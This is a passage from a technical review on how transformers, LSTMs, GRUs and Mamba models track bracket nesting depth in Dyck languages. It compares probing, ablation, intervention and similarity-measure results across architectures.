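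The only success came without a depth bound, probably because a low bound gives the network a second threshold to detect, one that the depth often reaches. In long random strings without a bound, the depth is usually well above zero, so the network makes fewer predictions near a threshold.

These results look much worse than Yao and colleagues' scores, partly because the standard is much higher. A length counts as solved only if the network gets every prediction right in 90% of strings. At 512 brackets, that takes about 99.98% accuracy per prediction if errors are independent. The nine encodings also didn't include the single rising number that worked for Yao and colleagues. The experiments included no recurrent network, so they show a weakness of transformers but not that an LSTM of the same size would have done better.

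Where a network normalizes its activations also matters. In *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention*, Zsámboki, Levi and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers on Dyck-(8,10), again with strings of up to 700 symbols. They used rotary position encoding, a common method that rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. They measured the distance between the network's probabilities for the next symbol and the true ones.

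Most current transformers use pre-norm, which normalizes the input to each attention or feed-forward block but not its output. Pre-norm networks did worst on longer strings. Networks that also normalized each block's output before adding it to the residual stream did best.

Zsámboki and colleagues explain this by noting that averaging dilutes the depth signal, and that normalizing the output can undo the dilution. Pre-norm adds the shrunken output to a residual stream whose other entries haven't shrunk, then normalizes them all together, so the depth signal stays just as faint relative to the others. The transformers in both Butoi and colleagues' study and *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* used pre-norm, so their poor results on long strings may reflect a standard design choice as much as a limit of attention.

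### How much data each architecture needs

A network may also fail because it hasn't seen enough examples. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues, 2026) measured how many training sequences each architecture needs to learn a task at lengths covered by its training. (This is not the Ebrahimi whose transformers learned to attend to the stack top.) The main task was to add numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number, and the study did not include brackets.

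One version of the task resembles bracket prediction because the network must give the running answer after every symbol. With remainders modulo 5 and sequences of up to 20 numbers, an LSTM needed 80 training sequences and a transformer needed about 2 million. The LSTM had one layer of 768 units, and the transformer had six layers of width 256.

Ebrahimi and colleagues argue that a recurrent network learns one update and uses it at every step, so training on short sequences also helps it with long ones. To test this, they trained a separate network on each length, added up the examples these networks needed, and divided the total by the number a single network needed to learn all the lengths together. A ratio above 1 means that learning one length helps with others.

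LSTMs scored well above 1 when they gave the answer after every symbol or only at the end. Transformers scored about 1 or less in every version. When the network had to write out the running answers after reading the whole sequence, the transformer scored 0.28, and training one transformer on all lengths took over three times as many examples as training a separate one for each length.

*Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026) reports a similar contrast on three tasks of this kind. A transformer learned two of the tasks but did not generalize beyond the training length, and on the third it fit only its training sequences. Two recurrent networks whose updates depend on their current state generalized to length 1,000 on all three.

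The gap should be smaller for brackets. Bracket depth is a plain sum, which a transformer can compute from an average. This doesn't work for remainders, because adding 1 anywhere in the sequence changes the answer, and sums of 4, 5 and 6 leave remainders of 4, 0 and 1 when divided by 5. Matched brackets can also be ignored once they close, whereas every number in an addition task affects the final answer. Yao and colleagues' transformers learned Dyck-(8,10) from the same 2 million tokens as the LSTMs and did better, so transformers don't always need far more data to learn nested brackets.

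### State space models

State space models combine features of both architectures. Like an LSTM, they have a fixed-size state and overwrite it at every step. But a layer's gates can't depend on its own old state, so these models can't use Hewitt and colleagues' construction, in which the gates use the hidden state to find the top of the stack.

Sarrof and colleagues' table avoids this by having one entry per depth. The second layer holds the table and receives the depth from the first layer as input, so its gates can select the right entry without depending on the layer's own state. Here are the steps for `([](`.

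| Symbol | Depth from layer 1 | Entry for depth 1 | Entry for depth 2 | Bracket the network reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | 1 | `(` | – | `(` |
| `[` | 2 | `(` | `[` | `[` |
| `]` | 1 | `(` | `[` | `(` |
| `(` | 2 | `(` | `(` | `(` |

In the last row, two brackets have opened at depth 2. Yao and colleagues' transformer needs its position entry to select the later one. The state space model doesn't need a position entry, because the later bracket has already replaced the earlier one in its state. If depth is bounded, the state space model's precision doesn't have to grow with the length of the string.

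For Dyck-(8,10), the ten entries take 30 bits and the depth takes 4, for a total of 34, close to the recurrent minimum of 31. Running time grows in proportion to input length, as in an LSTM. Because the gates in each layer don't depend on that layer's state, a computer can calculate them all at once and combine the updates in parallel, so training is faster than for an LSTM.

Sarrof and colleagues got near-perfect results with Mamba on the same language and range of lengths that Yao and colleagues tested. A network can therefore do well on this task without keeping every past token or using a specially chosen position encoding.

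On modular addition, though, Mamba behaves more like a transformer. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that when it gave the answer after every symbol or only at the end, it shared only slightly more between lengths than the transformer did, and far less than the LSTM. This is probably because the tasks require different updates. At each step, a Mamba layer multiplies each number in its state by a factor between 0 and 1 and then adds something. This lets the layer count up and down or replace an old bracket with a new one, but gives it no simple way to cycle through remainders indefinitely, which bounded nesting never requires.

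## Whether the two architectures represent depth in the same way

An LSTM counter stores depth as the size of one number, a recurrent stack stores it as the number of occupied slots, and Yao and colleagues' two-layer transformer stores it as an angle. A linear probe can still read the exact depth from all three.

### Why one probe reads every format

The probe gives each candidate depth j a score, which is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, and picks the candidate with the highest score. If a counter has the value d, the probe can multiply it by 2j and subtract j². This works because

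```
2jd − j² = d² − (d − j)²
```

and the right-hand side is highest when j equals d. In Hewitt and colleagues' stacks, the units of the occupied slots add up to d, so the probe can give every unit the weight 2j and again subtract j². For an angle, the weights can be the two coordinates of u(j), the direction for depth j. The score is then the cosine of the angle between u(d) and u(j), which is highest when the two directions are the same.

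A probe can succeed even before the transformer has turned its averages into an angle. With uniform attention and a start symbol, the first layer can output both d/i and 1/i. A probe that weights these by 2j and −j² gets the counter's score divided by i, and dividing every score by the same number doesn't change which is highest. Here are the scores after `([`, where the depth is 2, with m = 3.

| Format | Activations | Score for 0 | Score for 1 | Score for 2 | Score for 3 |
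|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter | 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Stack | two occupied slots | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Averages | d/i = 1, 1/i = 1/2 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Angle | (0.83, 0.55) | 0.83 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.92 |

However, a probe that outputs depth as a weighted sum can't recover it from the averages, because d is the ratio of d/i to 1/i. Such a probe may do fairly well on strings of similar length but fail on longer ones, which could partly explain why the depth probe that Sharma and colleagues fitted to short strings did so badly on long ones.

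### A test that separates the mechanisms

An LSTM counter computes each value by adding a step to the previous one, so if a researcher adds 1 to the cell state at some point, every later value is 1 too high. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) describes a hand-built LSTM that counts a's up and b's down in steps of size v and outputs "true" if its final value is at least v. Adding v to the cell state anywhere in the string would change the output from "false" to "true" for exactly the strings with equal numbers of a's and b's.

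In the two-layer transformer, the first layer computes the depth at each token by averaging over the tokens themselves. It never uses the depth that it computed for an earlier token. If a researcher changes the depth vector at one token, the depths at all later tokens stay the same. The table shows what happens in `([()])` if the edit raises the depth by 1 just after the second bracket. (The depth bound is high enough not to matter.)

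| Symbol | `(` | `[` | `(` | `)` | `]` | `)` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True depth | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| LSTM counter after the edit | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Transformer after the edit | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The test has to measure later depths as well as later predictions, because the transformer's second layer uses the depth vectors to find brackets. After `([()`, the second layer should attend to the opening square bracket at depth 2, but the edit has relabeled that bracket as depth 3. The only token left at depth 2 is the latest closing bracket, so it attends to itself. The network then gets one later prediction wrong, `)` instead of `]`, even though every later depth is right.

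A null result is weak evidence by itself, because the edit may have missed the model's representation of depth. A different edit should have a lasting effect in the transformer. Changing one closing bracket's contribution to the average from −1 to +1 would raise the depth by 2 from that token onwards, because every later token includes that bracket in its average. A transformer of this kind should therefore respond to a change in a token's value but not to a change in the running depth.

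The test doesn't distinguish a counter from a stack. If a researcher puts an extra round bracket in the first free slot of Hewitt and colleagues' LSTM and also makes it visible in the hidden state, all later depths rise by 1, as they would after an edit to a counter. But the network also predicts a round bracket as the next closing bracket, whatever was on top before, while an edit to a pure counter doesn't change the bracket type.

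Real networks would also give less tidy results than these constructions. In an LSTM with a forget gate of 0.99, about 37% of the edit would remain after 100 brackets. In a transformer with more than two layers, a later layer might compute the depth again from the depth vectors of earlier tokens, and an edit in the first layer could then spread to later tokens. Grant and colleagues prove that a transformer needs a new attention layer for each step of a running state, but they assume that a layer can advance the state by only one token. Their proof would not cover a transformer that combines longer stretches of tokens in each layer.

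### The test on counting tasks

Grant and colleagues made similar edits to networks trained on their counting tasks, in which a network reads some tokens followed by a trigger, then must produce the same number of tokens. One version has three kinds of token to count and a separate response token. Another uses a single token for both counting and responding. The recurrent networks had one layer, and the main transformers had two layers with one attention head.

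To edit the count, they trained a rotation of the network's activations that gathers the count into a few coordinates. They then copied those coordinates from one sequence into another at a single step and let the network continue. A trial succeeded only if every remaining token fitted the new count, so the score measures whether the edit lasts. In the LSTM, the rotation covered both the cell state and the hidden state. In the transformers, they edited the first layer's output. They also edited the input embeddings to change whether a token counts as +1 or −1. The table gives the share of successful trials in the version with separate tokens.

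| Network | Change the running count | Change one token's value |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 99.3% | not tested |
| GRU | 94.6% | not tested |
| Transformer, no position encoding | 11.1% | 88.2% |
| Transformer, rotary position encoding | 12.7% | 80.0% |

The two mechanisms would produce this pattern. The recurrent networks continue from whatever count is in their state. Inserting a new count has little effect on the transformers, but changing a token does affect them.

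In a cruder test, Grant and colleagues replaced a transformer's entire first-layer output at one response token with the output from a response token in a different sequence. In 96.4% of trials, the transformer with rotary position encoding still produced the number of tokens that its original sequence required. Each response token counts as −1, so a second layer that adds up the tokens would get the same total after the swap. A one-layer LSTM couldn't do this if its whole state were replaced, because it would retain nothing of the original sequence.

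Attention adds up a contribution from every token. The researchers tested this addition by putting extra contributions into the sum in a one-layer transformer without position encoding, trained on a simplified task. The network's stopping point moved as predicted in every trial.

The transformers with rotary encoding seem to have partly used position to decide when to stop, since they attended surprisingly little to the response tokens. Grant and colleagues then trained other transformers on sequences with extra tokens that aren't counted, so that position no longer revealed the count. The success rate for changing a token's value rose from 80.0% to 93.5%. A network trained on brackets has less to gain from using position, because a bracket's position reveals only whether the depth is odd or even.

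The recurrent networks also differed from one another in format. When the same token served for reading and responding, a rotation still isolated the count with 95.8% success in LSTMs, but with 37.0% success in GRUs. A plot of one such GRU suggests why. The GRU's state moves along a line as it reads, then jumps back to the start of a parallel line at the trigger. From there it moves in the same direction as before, at a speed that depends on how many tokens it must produce, whereas an LSTM counter would go back down.

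Even in the GRUs that count down, the count doesn't behave exactly like a variable in a program. Copying it worked less well when the numbers were large or far apart. This could be because the GRU tends to take smaller steps at higher values, or because it got less training on large numbers, since every sequence passes through the small numbers but only some reach the large ones.

These tasks resemble aⁿbⁿ more than a Dyck language, because the count rises once and then falls once. No published experiment seems to make the same edits in both an LSTM and a transformer trained on brackets.

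### Measuring similarity directly

One could also skip the question of mechanism and measure how similar two networks' activations are. A common measure is linear centered kernel alignment, or CKA. It runs both networks on the same tokens, puts the activations in two matrices X and Y with one row per token, subtracts the mean of each column, and computes

```
CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ )
```

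where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is between 0 and 1, and rotating or rescaling either network's activations doesn't change it. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) uses it to compare transformers trained on artificial grammars from different random starting points, and warns that a high value doesn't identify which features the networks share.

CKA is a poor way to tell whether a network stores depth as a counter or as an angle. For four tokens at depths 0, 1, 2 and 3, the CKA between the counter values and the unit vectors from Yao and colleagues' construction with m = 3 is about 0.99. The score is high because both formats place neighbouring depths close together and distant ones far apart. An LSTM and a transformer could therefore get a nearly perfect score while computing depth in different ways.

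Grant (2025) found something similar in *Model Alignment Search*, which compared GRUs with two-layer transformers on the counting task. The method learns a rotation for each network so that part of one network's activations can replace the corresponding part of the other's. It then tests whether the receiving network behaves as it should given the transferred activations, and reports the result for the worse of the two directions. Few transfers between the hidden states of GRUs and transformers worked, although these states looked more alike under CKA and a related measure than under this test.

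Transfers between the input embeddings worked much better. This makes sense if both networks represent each token as something to count or not, but use that information differently. The GRU adds it to a total in its state, while the transformer goes back to all the tokens at every step.

Networks with the same architecture can represent a count in different formats. Grant also trained GRUs to respond with the count's remainder after division by 4, or with the count rounded to the nearest multiple of 3. Each of these networks had a single editable number, but its format differed from the one in GRUs trained to reproduce the exact count.

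No one appears to have published a similarity score that directly compares LSTMs and transformers on a Dyck language. A high score would be weak evidence that they represent depth in the same way, because CKA can rate a counter and an angle as similar. A transfer test would be more informative, since it requires one network to use the other's representation of depth.

### Five architectures trained to report depth

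The closest comparison on brackets is *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026; first titled *Task Structure Reverses Layerwise State Encoding in Sequence Models*). Jiang trained the LSTMs described earlier, along with transformers, GRUs, Mamba and its successor Mamba-2, to report depths of up to 10 in Dyck-2 strings. All five had four layers and trained on 50,000 strings of 40 brackets. The table gives probe scores for depth, adjusted so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the networks' own accuracy on strings of 120 brackets.

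| Network | Probe, first layer | Probe, second layer | Accuracy at length 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.993 | 0.999 | 37.4% |
| GRU | 0.942 | 1.000 | above 73% |
| Mamba-2 | 0.829 | 0.999 | – |
| Mamba | 0.811 | 0.999 | 52.4% |
| LSTM | 0.732 | 0.998 | 61.6% |

By the second layer, the probe results were nearly the same for both architectures. The architectures still behaved very differently on longer strings, and the network whose depth was easiest to read in the first layer did worst.

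The transformer's high first-layer score is consistent with the averaging method, which needs only one layer because attention can collect all the earlier brackets at once. Its four attention heads behaved almost identically. Each put about 22% of its attention on brackets that were still open, and the difference between heads averaged 0.003. They spread their attention almost evenly over the prefix, with a slight preference for recent brackets, and the feed-forward network then extracted the depth.

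One LSTM layer is also enough in theory, so its score of 0.732 is surprising. The score may be low because Jiang's probes read each layer's output, not the cell state, and the tanh at the output squeezes large counts together. An LSTM's first layer could therefore hold an exact count that a linear probe of the output can't fully recover. The GRU's first layer scored much higher than the LSTM's, so the scores don't cleanly separate recurrent networks from transformers.

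The GRU's lead on long strings need not contradict the theory that LSTMs count better, because this task never requires a count above 10, and a GRU can count that far with steps of unequal size. The longer strings are probably harder partly because they are deeper. Jiang's generator opened a bracket with probability 0.55 and closed one with probability 0.45, so a longer string would tend to spend more time near the depth limit. The transformer was also at a disadvantage because its learned position vectors were untrained for positions above 40, though two other position encodings helped only slightly.

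Jiang also trained the same architectures on parity, where the network reports whether it has read an odd or even number of 1s, and the order was different. The LSTM's probe score was 0.203 in the third layer and reached 1 in the fourth, while the transformer's rose more gradually, to an average of 0.659 in the third layer. The layer at which a variable becomes readable therefore depends on the task as well as the architecture.

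The later version of the paper abandons the first version's explanation for the reversal, which was that parity requires a running update and brackets require a stack. A network that only reports depth doesn't need a stack, because depth is a running total, as the later version acknowledges. Jiang also wrote down predictions for three new tasks before training any networks on them, and none of the three held for both the transformer and Mamba.

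### Why depth survives the removal of one direction

Depth could still be read after Jiang removed a probe's direction, because a probe can read a variable along a different direction from the one the network stores it along.

Suppose one unit holds the depth d, and a second holds d + 0.2 when the stack top is round and d − 0.2 when it is square. The first unit is easier to read, so a probe may rely on it alone. If an ablation removes that unit, a new probe can still get the depth by rounding the second unit's value to the nearest whole number. Depth stored as an angle can also survive an ablation. If the angle's second coordinate is removed, the first still has a different value at each depth, which for m = 3 is 1, 0.97, 0.83 and 0.55 at depths 0 to 3. With eleven possible depths, a probe can also use up to ten directions, and removing one of the ten leaves nine.

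The new probe can adjust its weights to what remains, but the network's later layers can't, so they may fail even though the depth is still there. In one set of tests, depth-trained transformers and Mambas lost almost 80% of their above-chance accuracy when a single direction was removed at the most sensitive layer, and less than 0.1% when random directions were removed. Singh's result, in which one direction had a large effect on Shuffle-6, therefore shows that the output weights relied on that direction, but not that the network represented depth only there.

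Removing many directions, one after another, is a better test of whether a network needs the readable depth. The table shows Jiang's results for all five architectures, measured as the share of above-chance accuracy each network lost. Removing any 100 of a layer's 128 directions harms the network, so removing 32 gives a fairer comparison.

| Network | 32 probe directions | 32 random directions | 100 probe directions | 100 random directions |
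|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 83% | 4% | 93% | 59% |
| Mamba | 56% | 3% | 70% | 31% |
| Mamba-2 | 67% | 1% | 85% | 35% |
| GRU | 73% | 14% | 90% | 64% |
| LSTM | 57% | 28% | 86% | 63% |

The readable depth clearly matters to the output in the transformer and the two Mambas. The evidence is weaker for the GRU and weakest for the LSTM. Jiang made the cuts at the first layer where depth was readable, which was the first layer in the transformer and the second or third in the others, so the percentages don't measure which architecture depends most on depth.

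Even the clear results don't show how a network tracks depth. Ablating the depth representation would hurt performance whether the network used an average, a counter or a stack. Distinguishing these mechanisms would require changing the represented depth at a single token and measuring the effect on later tokens.

### A network trained on depth need not have a stack

Jiang's networks read strings with two bracket types but were trained to output only the depth, which doesn't depend on type. To find out how much this choice of task matters, Jiang trained some transformers and Mambas on depth and others on the type of the stack top, using the same strings. Jiang then tested how well a linear probe could identify the stack top in each group.

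Jiang tested the probe only at closing brackets after which the innermost bracket still open had been opened at least eight symbols earlier. Jiang also balanced the test examples so that neither the count of each bracket nor the last four symbols could be used to predict the answer. Guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| What the network learned to predict | Transformer, third layer | Mamba, third layer |
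|---|---|---|
| Type of the stack top | 96.1% | 80.4% |
| Exact depth | 54.3% | 50.3% |
| One of two depth classes | 56.0% | 54.8% |

Even a nonlinear probe can recover almost no information about the stack top from the depth-trained networks, so they evidently don't keep a stack of bracket types and count its entries. Their representation of depth is closer to what a network needs for Dyck-1, although the strings come from Dyck-2. The five-architecture comparison is therefore limited as evidence about networks that predict brackets, which must also track types. LSTMs and GRUs weren't part of this experiment and might behave differently.

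Networks can retain information that their training target leaves out. Jiang trained networks to predict only the class of the bracket at the top of the stack, in a version of the task with four bracket types grouped into two classes. A probe could still identify the exact type with up to 59% accuracy in the transformer and 51% in Mamba, compared with 25% by chance. Jiang had predicted no more than 30%.

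### Larger models

The difference between networks trained on depth and networks trained on the stack top did not appear when Jiang compared 1.4-billion-parameter versions of Mamba and Pythia, a family of transformer language models. Among models with similar accuracy on their tasks, a probe identified the stack top in about 84% to 87% of cases. The architectures had at first seemed to differ greatly, but the models in that comparison had reached different levels of accuracy. Training on ordinary text may already have taught these models to track brackets, since a probe did about as well on both models before any training on the bracket task.

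Other results did carry over. After Jiang trained Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M further to report depth on Dyck-2, depth became readable earlier in Pythia, the transformer, than in Mamba. The same was true for brackets in real Python code, where the probe came within one percentage point of its best accuracy 55% of the way through Pythia's layers and 83% of the way through Mamba's.

In both models, the probe read depth best in the last layer, but removing a depth direction did the most damage several layers earlier. When the probe's direction was removed in the last layer, Pythia lost 19% of its above-chance accuracy and Mamba lost less than 1%. The largest losses in earlier layers were 30% for Pythia and 46% for Mamba. Removing many directions gave less conclusive results. On Dyck-2, Pythia lost 92% and Mamba 71% when 256 probe directions were removed, but they also lost 42% and 10% when the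 same number of random directions were removed. These models have 768 units per layer, and the procedure usually failed to remove all the information that a probe could read.

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared a transformer, Pythia-160M, with a recurrent model, Mamba-130M, on ordinary English. Both models had been trained on the same text. Their individual units hardly matched, so the researchers trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's activations into features, only a few of which are active at once. They then ran both models on a million tokens and, for each Pythia feature, found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most closely with it.

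| Pythia-160M compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Mamba-130M | 0.74 |
| Another Pythia trained from a different random start | 0.76 |
| The same Pythia with retrained autoencoders | 0.81 |

Changing the architecture thus made little more difference than retraining the same one. Over 30% of Pythia's features had a correlation above 0.95 with a feature in Mamba. But the closest matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single word, a digit or a punctuation mark. More complex features matched less closely, and the autoencoders may have missed features that differ between the models. Like a probe, a correlation between features can show that both models represent something without showing how they compute it.

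Wang and colleagues compared how a transformer and the recurrent model Mamba continue a repeated pattern. If word B followed word A earlier in a text, both models tend to predict B when A appears again. In the transformer, one attention head labels B with the word before it, and a later head uses that label to find B when A returns. Mamba also stores the two words together and uses A to retrieve B, but it writes them into its recurrent state, mainly in the 17th layer, one token after B has appeared. The transformer keeps this information in B's own vector until attention from a later token retrieves it.

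At this level of description, the two models use the same algorithm but store the information in different places. The lookup of an open bracket could well be similar across architectures in this sense. The handling of depth is less likely to be similar, because a recurrent network has to update depth at every bracket, whereas a stored word can stay unchanged until the model uses it.
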